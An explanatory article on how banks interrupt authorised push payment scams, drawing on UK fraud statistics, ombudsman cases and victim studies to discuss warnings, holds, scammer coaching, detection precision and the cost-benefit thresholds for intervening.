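# What banking fraud interventions teach about interrupting people effectively

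## How a bank can interrupt a payment

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives people into sending money from their own accounts. Banks try to stop these payments by interrupting them, but many victims carry on regardless. An interruption is anything that breaks into an action before it is complete, such as a check, a warning, a delay, a conversation or a refusal. British banks have interrupted customers on a large scale for years, and regulators and researchers have measured some of the results. Those results also interest people who design AI agents, which take actions such as running code or making purchases and often ask a person for approval first.

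### A payment that passes the security checks

Most bank security is designed to confirm that the person ordering a payment is the account holder. In unauthorised fraud, a thief makes the payment without the account holder's consent, using a stolen card number or breaking into an online account. Passwords, fingerprints and one-time passcodes keep many of these thieves out. But in an APP scam, the customer uses the right password and their own phone, and wants the payment to go through. Criminals can therefore exploit payments that pass the usual authentication, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

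A fraud can count as "unauthorised" even when the customer was deceived into helping. Suppose a caller talks a customer into reading out a one-time passcode, then uses it to spend money on the customer's card. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, counts that loss as unauthorised fraud in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) because the criminal made the payment.

Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. UK Finance does not publish an equivalent rate for APP scams. The average APP case cost about £2,300, compared with £158 for the average card fraud.

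### Wrong payee or false purpose

UK Finance divides APP scams into eight types, in two groups. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes to a criminal, as when a homebuyer sends a deposit to what looks like the solicitor's new account. In a "malicious payee" scam, the money reaches the intended payee but the purpose is false, such as buying a car that does not exist or investing in a fictitious fund.

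The table gives the British figures for 2025. The last two columns come from dividing the totals.

| Group | Scam type | Cases | Losses | Average loss per case | Payments per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Changed invoice or payment details | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 | 1.6 |
| Redirection | Impersonation of a chief executive | 197 | £5.6m | £28,000 | 1.3 |
| Redirection | Impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 | 3.2 |
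| Redirection | Other impersonation | 18,435 | £36.9m | £2,000 | 1.7 |
| Malicious payee | Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 | 1.5 |
| Malicious payee | Investment | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 | 3.8 |
| Malicious payee | Romance | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 | 9.7 |
| Malicious payee | Advance fee (pay now to release a larger sum or goods) | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,400 | 3.5 |

The two groups need different interruptions. A victim of redirection is mistaken about whose account it is, which the bank can look up. A victim of a false investment may know whose account it is but be mistaken about the business behind it, and the bank may know very little about that business. UK Finance believes that name checks and warnings can catch redirection earlier, but that investors who trust the payee "are likely to proceed with a payment regardless of warnings".

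Investment and romance scams also tend to involve several payments, which could give the bank several chances to step in. But the first payments are often small and look ordinary, and they make the later, larger ones harder to spot.

Redirection made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, so the growth has come in the scams where a name check helps least. UK Finance thinks publicity and warnings probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. They may, but the report includes no test that would separate their effect from that of criminals moving to other scams.

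### How much money is lost

In the first half of 2026, British victims lost £316m to authorised push payment (APP) scams in 138,345 cases, according to UK Finance figures reported by Business Quarter in November. Each case is one account, so the same person can be counted twice. Losses rose 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. APP scams now account for nearly half of all UK payment fraud losses, up from 35% in 2020. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at £126.3m. Purchase scams made up about 69% of cases but only £66m of losses.

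A similar shift occurred in Ireland, where deception of the payer made up 67.2% of credit-transfer fraud in 2025, up from 45.6% the year before, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). The same release cites research in which 38% of fraud victims never told their bank or any authority, so counts of reported fraud probably understate the total.

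Whether APP scams in Britain are growing depends partly on which date is used to count them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), examines, among other things, the reimbursement requirement, the rule in force since October 2024 that payment firms must refund most victims of APP scams. In the rule's first year, the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower on average than in 2023, a reduction of £73m a year. Yet UK Finance reports that losses rose by 19% in 2025.

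Most of the conflict comes from how the two sources date a scam. UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the claim, and Frontier Economics uses the date the scam happened. If someone pays into a false investment in March 2024, discovers the truth a year later and the bank closes the claim in June 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025 and Frontier Economics counts it in 2024. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures agreed.

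Neither count is complete. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before some of that year's victims had come forward, and it draws no conclusion about long-running scams. Its main analysis covers only Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant transfers. UK Finance also counts international payments, where APP losses rose by 40% in 2025 to £69.6m. It argues that late discovery alone cannot explain the rapid rise in malicious payee scams.

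Domestic losses most likely fell in the first year of the new rule, and scams have since increased. Frontier Economics itself found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly small ones. Slow discovery is a poor explanation for the latest increase, because most of the cases in the 2026 figures are purchase scams, which victims notice fairly soon when the parcel doesn't arrive.

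### The path of one payment

Joan, an invented customer, owes a builder £4,000 for a bathroom. A criminal has broken into the builder's email and sent her the invoice again with a different account number. On Thursday evening she opens her banking app to pay it. About 79% of APP scam payments in 2025 also went through mobile banking.

The bank can first interrupt Joan after she types the builder's name and account details, before she confirms anything. It runs a name check, which compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. Britain calls this service Confirmation of Payee, and the European Union calls it Verification of Payee. The account belongs to a stranger, so the app tells her that the names do not match. Joan might ring the builder, or she might assume that he uses his wife's account and tap "continue". If she had been sending the £4,000 to a sham investment firm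 with an account in the firm's own name, the check would have found a match.

Next the bank's software gives the payment a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be a scam. Joan doesn't see this happen. A new payee or an amount that is large for her can raise the score. Some systems also track how a customer uses the app and look for changes from her habits. The fraud-detection firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin recommend this approach in a foreword to UK Finance's report, though they have a commercial interest in it. Mobile networks have also begun to send banks live signals that may point to a scam. The bank uses the score to choose which of the later interruptions, if any, Joan will face, but the score doesn't stop the payment by itself.

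If the score is high enough, the app shows a warning screen. It may ask what the payment is for and, if Joan picks "paying a bill", describe how criminals alter invoices. Up to this point she can still choose to go ahead, and a person in a hurry can get past both the name check and the warning in a few seconds.

After Joan confirms the payment, the bank still controls the £4,000. If it suspects a scam, it can place a hold, which delays this one payment. Joan cannot dismiss the hold with a tap, but she can wait for it to end. In the meantime, the builder may ring to ask where his money is.

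A hold also gives staff time to phone Joan and ask how she got the account details, a question that would probably expose this scam quickly. Staff at a branch could ask her in person. The Banking Protocol also trains branch staff to spot the signs of a scam and alert the local police. But branches handled only about 1% of APP scam payments in 2025. These payments were large and made up 6% of the losses.

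Finally, the bank can refuse to make the payment, even if Joan wants to go ahead. She could still try to send the money from an account elsewhere.

If none of this happens or works, the £4,000 leaves through Faster Payments and lands almost at once in a mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. Only the receiving bank can then interrupt the fraud, by freezing the funds. It may do so because its own software flags the incoming payment as suspicious. Otherwise it depends on an alert from Joan's bank. UK Finance describes a shared platform on which banks can open a case and pass on the details in real time.

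### Why little time remains afterwards

That alert usually has to come from Joan, who does not yet know that anything is wrong and may not find out until the builder asks about his invoice the following week. Whoever controls the mule account can move the money within minutes. It can go to a "second-generation" mule account, which receives funds from another mule and has no direct link to the victim, and each further transfer can be as fast as the first. If payments waited overnight before reaching the other bank, Joan would have until morning to change her mind. Instant payments remove that delay, and they are now the normal route for scam payments. Faster Payments carried about 94% of APP scam payments in 2025 and 80% of the losses.

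Victims of false investments are in a worse position because they may take years to discover the loss. By then, a freeze at the receiving bank is of little use, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what happened before the money left.

A refund repairs the victim's finances, but the criminals keep the stolen money unless a bank has frozen it in time. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost between October 2024 and March 2026, but this figure covers only its own scheme, which excludes international payments, among others.

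### What an interruption costs

Banks could catch more scams by interrupting more payments, but nearly all payments are honest. The Central Bank of Ireland estimates that fraud of every kind affects roughly 1 in 10,000 payments in Ireland, so a measure applied to every payment almost always affects someone who doesn't need it.

*Friction* is the time and effort an interruption takes and the annoyance it causes, including for people who were doing nothing risky. Frontier Economics concluded that stronger controls appear to have added friction in some cases, though it found limited evidence of serious wider harm. UK Finance's claim that the industry has put up more hurdles for criminals "without creating friction for consumers" is therefore hard to believe.

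A *false alarm* is an interruption of a legitimate action. If Joan's invoice had been genuine, a hold would have delayed a legitimate payment to the builder.

*Habituation* means paying less attention to a signal after seeing it many times. If Joan has seen the same warning on twenty legitimate payments, she may well not read it on the twenty-first.

To *override* an interruption is to go ahead with the action anyway, as Joan does when she taps "continue" after the name check. Overriding is the correct response to a false alarm, so a bank that knows only how many customers overrode a warning cannot tell how many of them it failed to protect.

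## Why victims carry on after being warned

Scam victims carry on after a warning for at least four reasons. Some don't notice it. Some read it but assume it's a general notice unrelated to their payment. Some are on the phone to a scammer who predicted the warning and told them how to answer it. Others have doubts but keep paying because they are frightened, hopeful or desperate to recover money they have already sent.

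A remedy that works for one of these people may do nothing for another. A bolder warning could get the attention of a customer who has stopped reading warnings, but it won't help much when a caller has just told the customer to expect it. There is no good estimate of how common each reason is, and a victim can have more than one.

### What 17 victims remembered

In *Mental States* (2022), Wen, Xu and colleagues asked 17 people in China who had lost money to online scams whether the payment platform had shown them a warning, and what they thought of it. The researchers were from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. They reported the answers as percentages, which represent very small numbers of people.

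| What the victim reported | Share of the 17 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Met a warning while paying | 53% | 9 |
| Skipped the warning | 35% | 6 |
| Wondered why the warning had appeared | 29% | 5 |
| Explained the warning away | 24% | 4 |
| Asked the scammer about the warning | 12% | 2 |

Of the nine people who got a warning, six skipped one and five wondered about one, so at least two did both, perhaps on different payments.

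The interviewees were all aged 18 to 25 and had been to university, and 15 were women. Their experience may differ from that of, for example, a retired man who moves his savings because a caller persuaded him to. They had also all lost money, so the interviews left out anyone whom a warning had stopped and cannot show how often warnings work. The platform may not have shown a warning to the eight people who reported none, or they may have forgotten it or not taken it in.

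### Warnings that people no longer see

Habituation could explain why someone taps through a warning and later doesn't remember it. Researchers first studied it mostly in laboratories, where they showed people many computer security warnings in one sitting. A bank customer might take a year to see as many, so attention may fade faster in the laboratory than in ordinary life.

People in a laboratory also usually have nothing to lose. In 2019 Busse and colleagues repeated an earlier habituation experiment but added a financial incentive. According to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), they apparently could not reproduce the original data. They had also changed the statistical test, so it is unclear whether the original effect was weak or people behave differently when money is at stake.

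*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found, in two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, that people who are used to ignoring everyday notifications also tune out security warnings they have never seen before. It argues that this can happen even to people who know the difference between a warning and a notification. The effect was smaller when the warning looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different kind of response.

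A customer may ignore a scam warning the first time she sees it if it looks like the box that offers her paperless statements every month. The remedy is to send fewer routine messages and make the scam warning look and work differently from them.

Habituation explains well why someone in a hurry taps past a warning, but not why a customer would lie to the bank's staff over several phone calls. Banks may find it hard to tell the two kinds of customer apart from records of who went ahead. American banks told the US Government Accountability Office that customers often ignore scam warnings until it is too late (*Financial institutions face challenges in warning consumers about payment scams*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024), but "ignore" could cover any of the four reasons.

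### Warnings that seem meant for someone else

Some of the people Wen and colleagues interviewed had read and understood the warning. When asked why they hadn't thought about the risk, they said they had taken the warning for a general one that wasn't aimed at them, or for a bug in the platform.

Wen and colleagues built a model around these answers. Older models treat a warning as a message from a sender to a receiver, and are used to find the point at which the receiver misses or misunderstands it. The new model adds a filter before the person starts to think about the message. What passes through the filter depends on her state of mind, which has four sources: personal traits, abilities, current aims and dealings with the scammer. She considers a warning if it fits what she expects, but otherwise assumes that it is for somebody else and moves on.

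Suppose a student believes she has found part-time work buying goods for an online shop, which will reimburse her and pay her a commission. She thinks of the payment she is making as part of her job. A screen headed "Beware of fraud" doesn't describe what she believes she is doing, so she assumes it is meant for someone else and closes it.

The model accounts well for the six people who skipped the warning. It is less convincing for the five who wondered why the warning had appeared, because it caught their attention even though they didn't expect it. Some of them then found a harmless explanation for it, which suggests that people can also dismiss a warning after thinking about it. The model came from these interviews, so they can't also be used to test it. The team tried new warnings on Alipay, and fewer fraud cases followed, but the new wording differed from the old in several ways.

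Customers who think a warning is generic are often right. The Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, described one example in its decision *DRN-5598937*. A company director had sent £23,500 to a scammer despite a series of warnings from Zempler Bank. Most were standard screens that the bank showed to customers making similar payments. The ombudsman thought this had probably made it easier for the scammer to present them as standard procedure.

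A warning has to give the customer a reason to think something is wrong with this particular payment, and the bank can only do that if it knows something about the payment and is willing to say it. Making a general warning larger or redder doesn't provide that reason. According to the American banks, many customers believe they will never fall for a scam, which makes general warnings even less likely to work.

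### How scammers coach people past the bank

Coaching often starts before the bank has shown any warning, because the scammer needs the victim's trust first. In November 2024, the director in the Zempler case, whom the decision calls Mr C, was suspicious of a call from a number he didn't recognise. He asked the caller to ring back from one of the bank's numbers, and the caller faked one (spoofing). The caller also knew the name of Mr C's business and the last four digits of his card, and said that someone had tried to use the card in a part of the country he had recently visited. By then Mr C believed he was talking to his bank and had to move his money quickly to protect it.

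The caller stayed on the line while Mr C used the app and described each screen before it appeared, so a warning that might have surprised him instead confirmed that the caller knew the bank's systems. Zempler argued that Mr C should have noticed that the caller was telling the kind of story described in its warning about "safe account" calls. But Mr C thought that the warning and the caller came from the same organisation, and it isn't absurd to believe a member of the bank's staff who says that a message from the bank is routine.

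The scammer also told Mr C how to answer the app's questions. The app asked whether someone on the phone was telling him to make the payment. If he had chosen "yes", it would have shown a message saying that this was a scam and that he should end the call. The bank had no record of his choice, but the ombudsman concluded that he had probably chosen "no" on the caller's instructions. He then gave the purpose of the payment as paying a bill, although he thought he was moving money to his own company's new account. Because the scammer had dictated that answer, the app showed a warning that was mostly about fake invoices.

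The name check also failed, because Mr C had typed his company's name and the account belonged to someone else. He can't remember why he carried on. The ombudsman noted that scammers have invented many explanations for a failed name check, and that the caller may have used one here.

Other scammers turn the victim against the bank's staff. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698*, a caller told Mr A, who was over 80, that there was a fraudster inside the Co-operative Bank and that he could help catch them by making payments from his account. This gave Mr A a reason to lie to the bank, because anyone who answered the phone might be the suspect. The caller also told him to keep the investigation secret, which cut him off from anyone else who might have recognised the scam.

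Mr A sent £12,013 in two payments in July 2024. The bank held both payments and spoke to him four times while the scammer listened in. In every call, staff asked whether anyone had told him to lie or coached him on what to say, giving the example of someone posing as the police or the bank, and he said no.

Mr A told the bank he was paying a builder. He could explain how he had found the builder, what work the man had done, how the invoices had arrived and why there were two payments. Joan, who really was paying for a bathroom, could have truthfully given much the same answers. During one call, an adviser asked Mr A about an invoice and the call cut off. The ombudsman believed the scammer had ended it, presumably to prepare Mr A's answer, but to the bank it sounded like an ordinary dropped call. Mr A rang back and answered persuasively.

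The ombudsman had listened to recordings of these calls, so this account relies less on the victim's memory than interviews do. But only disputed cases reach an ombudsman, so they can't show how common coaching is. Other evidence that it is widespread comes from interviews with 20 British victims of impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams, which the consumer organisation Which? commissioned in 2022. Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* identifies coaching victims past their bank's warnings and creating a sense of urgency as the two main ways scammers got them to pay. Which? was campaigning for better refunds at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise how little victims could have done.

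Scam victims sometimes give false answers partly by choice. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861491*, Mrs D lost more than £18,000 to a false investment. She had misled several financial firms about her payments and falsely denied downloading screen-sharing software. The ombudsman attributed her answers to "coaching from the scammer and her own volition". She thought the investment was real, partly because a relative seemed to be making money from it, and the firms' questions were an obstacle to investing. In *DRN-5493690* (2025), a Lloyds customer also hid the purpose of her payments, and the ombudsman doubted that further questions would have changed her answers.

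A better-written warning is unlikely to defeat coaching, because its text is fixed and the scammer can respond to it. The ombudsman in Mr C's case described the caller as a "competing narrative" that could react to each screen and to each of Mr C's worries. The bank needs evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's answers, or a way to get the customer off the call and talking to someone else.

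Extra time may not be enough by itself. Mr A, who was under instructions to tell no one, still made his second payment nearly 24 hours after the first, and even asked the bank to lift a delay. Mr C changed his mind soon after he spoke to his wife, who suspected a scam. This suggests that a second opinion may work better than a wait, though two cases can't prove it.

### Doubting and paying anyway

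In a long scam, the victim may see several warnings and have more to lose each time. *"It Felt Real" Victim Perspectives on Platform Design and Longer-Running Scams* (Xiao, Xiao and Shen, 2025) reports interviews with 25 people in China, aged 22 to 58, about how such scams had kept them involved.

One victim paid 100 yuan into a fake trading platform, saw the balance rise to 120 yuan two days later and withdrew it. After that, a warning that the platform might be a fraud would have contradicted what he had seen. The operators of platforms like this one then pushed for larger deposits, for example by reserving "VIP strategies" for people who had put in more than 10,000 yuan. When victims tried to withdraw larger sums, the operators blamed a compliance review. A fake customer service desk reassured one man who asked about a delayed withdrawal with a prompt, polite answer about settlement times.

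Doubt didn't always make people leave. A retired teacher who lived alone came to suspect that his cryptocurrency group was a scam, but he hesitated to quit because its members had become his daily company. A shopkeeper in a similar group asked why withdrawals took so long, and other members mocked him. He stopped posting but kept reading the messages so he wouldn't miss anything.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, describe compliance as building up during an interaction rather than coming from a single error of judgement. They interviewed 71 people whom police in Chongqing, China, had registered as fraud victims, and divided their accounts into three stages. First, the scammer makes the contact seem plausible, for instance by posing as a shop's customer service. Next, the scammer arouses hope or fear, often after moving the conversation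 to a private channel. Finally, the victim keeps paying even as contradictions appear.

Many victims said that the scammer promised a payout and then announced a problem. One was told that a loan was ready but "frozen", and that another transfer would release it. People who had started paying to gain something were now paying to avoid a loss. Economists call spent money that can't be recovered a *sunk cost*. It shouldn't affect the next decision, but it often does, and here the scammer claims that it can be recovered after all. One victim told Wen and colleagues "I had to believe in him", despite sometimes suspecting that the scammer was a liar.

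Both sets of interviews rely on people's memories, and people may make their story neater once they know how it ended. Huang and colleagues also surveyed a university, comparing 409 students who had fallen for a scam with 409 people who had not reported one. The victims scored higher on a test of gullibility and lower on a test of how much they value finding out the truth. But they took the tests after the scam, and losing money to a scammer might well lead someone to describe themselves as gullible.

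Telling these victims that the payment may be a scam adds little to what they already suspect. It may help more to tell them that another payment won't bring back the earlier ones, and to make it easy for them to stop without first admitting they were fooled. In an interview published by Mastercard, the criminologist Elisabeth Carter says that direct confrontation can reinforce denial, and recommends explaining the evidence without judgement. She adds that scammers often teach victims to see the bank as an interfering opponent, so staff have to overcome that view first. This is expert advice rather than a trial result. Xiao and colleagues think a single pop-up is unlikely to interrupt a long scam. That seems plausible, but they didn't test one.

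### Are victims "under a spell"?

People who work on fraud often say that victims are under a spell. Santander has a "Break the Spell" team, and Mr A told the ombudsman that he had been completely under the scammers' spell. The phrase describes how someone can hear an accurate warning, say they understand it and still pay. It is also kinder than calling victims stupid, and it better fits someone like Mr C, who worked as an IT consultant.

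Many victims are clearly still thinking, though the phrase suggests otherwise. Mr C tested the caller with a sensible check, but it was easy to fake. When the scammer began trying to take card payments for recipients Mr C had no connection with, he noticed that the story had stopped making sense and turned to his wife. Most of what he did was reasonable for someone who believed his bank was on the phone. Mr A followed the bank's questions well enough to answer them in convincing detail. The victims in the Which? interviews often questioned the scammer or tried to check the story.

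Other victims were busy. A woman whom Which? calls Susan was caring for her dying father when a message arrived, apparently from her daughter, asking for about £2,200 to repay a loan. She first thought that she didn't have time for this, and she sent the money. When the scammer asked for another £3,100, she realised what had happened.

Describing victims as under a spell also draws attention to their state of mind and away from the scammer, who does much to produce it. Carter compares the scammer's language to coercive control, in which one person uses a pattern of pressure to dominate another. In a commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, the psychologists Jacob Stanley and David Smith write that vulnerability "unfolds over time", and they want researchers to study scams as they happen instead of profiling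 people at risk.

The idea of a spell is also little help in choosing an interruption, because it can be used to explain a delay's success or failure afterwards but not to predict it. The ombudsman in Mr A's case reasoned that a longer delay would not have saved Mr A because he was under the scammer's spell. Yet a member of Santander's team told The Independent that some victims have doubts by the time her team contacts them, because they have had time to think since the bank's first call.

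## Which payments to interrupt, and how success is measured

A bank has to choose which payments to interrupt before it knows what the customer believes or who is on the phone with her. It estimates how likely each payment is to be a scam and weighs the possible loss against the downsides of interrupting it.

### How software scores a payment

The estimate starts from signals, which are recorded facts about the payment, the customer and the receiving account. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. The simulator's scoring model uses the amount, the hour, the customer's payments over the past 90 days, and whether the customer has used this device or paid this person before. It also uses a shared directory that records the receiving account's age, how many payments it has received and whether other institutions have linked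 it to fraud. According to Frontier Economics, British banks increasingly buy data from outside firms about receiving accounts and how customers handle their devices.

Joan's £4,000 payment is large for her and goes to a new payee, but the same is true of many payments to honest builders. A model learns from past payments, labelled as scams or legitimate, how often each combination of signals indicated a scam. It then scores Joan's payment. One British bank told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 models and combines their results.

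Ideally the score is a *calibrated* probability, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the payments scored at 2% turn out to be scams. Some models only rank payments from least to most suspicious. A bank can use a ranking to find the thousand most suspicious payments of the day, but the ranking doesn't show how likely the thousandth is to be a scam, so the bank can't tell from it whether that payment is worth a phone call.

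The bank then picks a threshold, the score above which it acts. It can set several, as in the Brazilian simulator, where an analyst reviews payments above one score and the software refuses payments above a higher one. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026), the bank instead decides what share of legitimate transactions it is willing to flag, and the software keeps moving the threshold to stay near that share.

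### Why most alerts are wrong

Scams are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags legitimate payments. At the Irish rate of about 1 fraud in 10,000, 1,000,000 payments would include 100 scams. A detector that catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments would catch 80 scams and flag 9,999 legitimate payments. Only 1 in 126 of its 10,079 alerts would be correct.

That last figure is the detector's *precision*, the share of interrupted payments that were scams or errors. Its false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate payments it flags, is 1%, even though more than 99% of its alerts are wrong.

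| False-alarm rate | Scams caught | False alarms | Total alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 | about 1 in 14 |
| 0.04% | 80 | 400 | 480 | 1 in 6 |

Fraud specialists often report the number of false alerts for each true one, which *Mixed Quantum-Classical Method For Fraud Detection with Quantum Feature Selection* (2022) calls the false alarm ratio. Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, reported a ratio of 5:1 in a 2024 trial, or about 1 correct alert in 6. Three partners each built models on past payments from British banks. The models detected 40% more fraud on average, and *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations* put the value of this improvement at more than £112m a year. But the payments had already happened, so the trial couldn't show how much of the £112m would have been saved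 by interrupting customers.

Precision, the share of alerts that are right, can also be high because the test data contain an unusual amount of fraud. Bourla's detector caught 28% of the fraud in a test on online purchases, with a precision of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 0.167%, but 3.4% of those purchases were fraudulent. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same where only 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, about 1 alert in 60 would be right.

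The AUC, a common overall measure of accuracy, can also mislead. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed information about the receiving account's past payments from the model, the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but precision fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the share of victims' money that the model flagged fell from 88% to 43%. The AUC mostly reflects the millions of payments that score below the few a bank acts on.

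Better models can raise precision without missing more fraud. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) used data from the Spanish bank BBVA to raise the precision of card-fraud alerts from about 12% to 41% while still catching 89% of the fraud.

A bank can also check only the payments where scams are more common. Suppose that only a tenth of payments go to new payees but nine-tenths of scams do. Among those 100,000 payments, the detector in the first row of the table would catch 72 scams and raise 999 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 15 would be right. This estimate is optimistic because the detector probably used "new payee" as a signal already, so it would be worse at telling scams from genuine payments within that group. Checking only new payees would also miss later payments to the same scammer, which are common in romance scams.

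### When an interruption is worth its cost

An alert that is wrong 125 times out of 126 may still be worth sending if it costs little and the loss it could prevent is large. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the payment is a scam.
- *s* is the share of scams that the interruption stops.
- *L* is the loss if the scam succeeds.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting, including friction for honest customers.

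If the bank lets the payment through, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it interrupts, it pays *c* and can still expect to lose *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, because some victims carry on. Interrupting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive a simpler version in which the bank acts whenever the probability of fraud is greater than the cost of acting divided by the payment amount. A €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so it is worth spending €10 to contact the customer, even though the payment is probably legitimate. The rule needs calibrated scores. It also assumes that the bank stops every fraud it detects, which sets *s* to 1. This assumption is reasonable when a thief has stolen a card and the owner answers the phone, but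 it fails for someone like Mr A, who lost his money despite four conversations with his bank.

Suppose instead that an interruption stops 30% of scams and the average loss is £2,000. Interrupting a scam then saves £600 on average, so a £1 warning pays for itself when *p* is above 0.17%, and a £15 phone call when *p* is above 2.5%. These values are invented, but they show how much depends on precision. Showing warnings for the 10,079 alerts in the first row of the table would cost £10,079 and save £48,000. Phone calls for the same alerts would also save £48,000, but would cost about £151,000. With the more precise detector in the second row, the bank would make only 1,080 calls, at a cost of £16,200.

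These totals reflect the average alert, but payments just above the threshold are less likely to be scams. A bank should therefore apply the rule to each payment and not only check that the alerts break even overall.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the possible loss:

| Possible loss | A £1 warning pays above | A £15 call pays above |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 1.7% | 25% |
| £2,000 | 0.17% | 2.5% |
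| £20,000 | 0.017% | 0.25% |

A £20,000 transfer is worth a warning even when it is not much more likely to be fraudulent than the average payment. But the potential loss can be larger than the payment itself, because a long scam often starts with a small payment. A bank that considers only the £100 being sent will tend to ignore that first payment, when the victim has least to lose by stopping.

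The cost of interrupting a payment is harder to estimate than the loss from a missed fraud. *FraudFox* (2026) counts the cost of an investigation separately from the business that a bank or shop may lose by annoying an honest customer. Bourla uses a card-industry benchmark to test a weighting in which one false alarm costs as much as 13 missed frauds. With that weighting, flagging payments is worthwhile only if about 93% of the flags are correct. Only 86% of the flags from Bourla's detector were correct, so using it was worse than flagging nothing. The weighting is meant for wrongly refused purchases, which can lose a shop a customer for good. It would be far too high for a warning that an honest customer can dismiss in a few seconds.

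### From a warning to a refusal

A bank should pay £15 for a phone call only if calls stop more scams than warnings do. Suppose a call stops 60% of scams and a warning stops 30%. For a possible loss of £2,000, a call saves £600 more per scam than a warning and costs £14 more per payment, so it is the better choice when *p* is above about 2.3%. The bank should then let a payment through when *p* is below 0.17%, show a warning when it is between 0.17% and 2.3%, and phone the customer when it is higher.

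The result is a graduated system in which riskier payments face stronger and more expensive measures, including holds and refusals. Frontier Economics found that British firms were moving in this direction. Many had stopped relying on simple limits on the amount and had begun analysing each payment to choose a warning. Eight firms reported introducing holds for payments that looked high-risk, and some had set up specialist teams for the most difficult cases.

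The stronger interventions can handle only a limited number of payments because they need staff. In the Brazilian simulation, the bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst gets to it in that time, the payment goes through. With six analysts and fixed thresholds, about 2% of alerts expired before an analyst got to them, and victims lost 12% of the money at stake. With three analysts, 77% expired and victims lost 32%.

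Raising the threshold as the queue grew kept most alerts from expiring. This approach lost more money than fixed thresholds with six analysts, but about the same with three. With fixed thresholds, scheduling analysts to work when alerts arrived cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%, without adding hours. The simulation uses assumed values for how long a review takes and how often analysts are right, so its exact percentages may not apply to a real bank.

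This calculation leaves out habituation, which false alarms make worse. If habituation cut *s* from 0.3 to 0.05, the 10,079 warnings would save only £8,000, less than they cost at £1 each. A bank could also stop fewer scams by sending more warnings. If it lowered its threshold and flagged 85 scams instead of 80, but the extra false alarms reduced *s* from 0.3 to 0.25, it would stop about 21 scams instead of 24.

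How quickly this happens among bank customers is uncertain. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), a study of software that listens for scams during phone calls, argues that false alerts could lead people to ignore the protection or switch it off. The software flagged one legitimate call because an agent said "payment" while discussing a fee. British firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures for false alarms or delayed legitimate payments, so there is no market-wide estimate of how many needless interruptions customers face.

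### What an abandoned payment means

The decision rule depends on *s*, the share of scams an interruption stops, but banks often instead publish how much money customers decided not to send after a warning. National Australia Bank (NAB) introduced payment alerts in March 2023. According to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*, the bank's fraud software checks a payment when the customer enters a payee for the first time. If the payment looks unusual for that customer, they may see an alert with a checklist.

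NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that customers abandoned A$48.5m of payments after alerts in November and December 2024. A later NAB release (2025) reports that customers received almost a million alerts and abandoned more than A$195m of payments between October 2024 and March 2025. NAB separately reports that the bank itself stopped or recovered more than A$48m in those six months, which is a different measure from the A$48.5m that customers chose not to send.

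An abandoned payment isn't necessarily a scam stopped. A customer who sees an alert and backs out of sending A$3,000 may have recognised a scam and kept her money. She may have been paying a real roofer and lost her nerve, in which case the alert cost the roofer a deposit. Or a scammer may have told her to send the money from an account at another bank, and she lost it anyway. NAB's figure counts all three outcomes the same way. It may also include people who noticed a mistyped account number, which is useful but doesn't prevent a scam.

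In the first few months of the scheme, customers abandoned 12% of the payments that triggered an alert (NAB, 2023). NAB hasn't published what share of its alerts were correct. If 1 in 14 was, about 71 of every 1,000 flagged payments were scams. Customers would have abandoned 120, so at least 49 of those weren't scams, even if every victim stopped. If only 30% of victims stopped, just 21 of the 120 were scams. With a more precise detector, more of the abandoned payments would be scams, but the abandonment rate alone can't show how many were.

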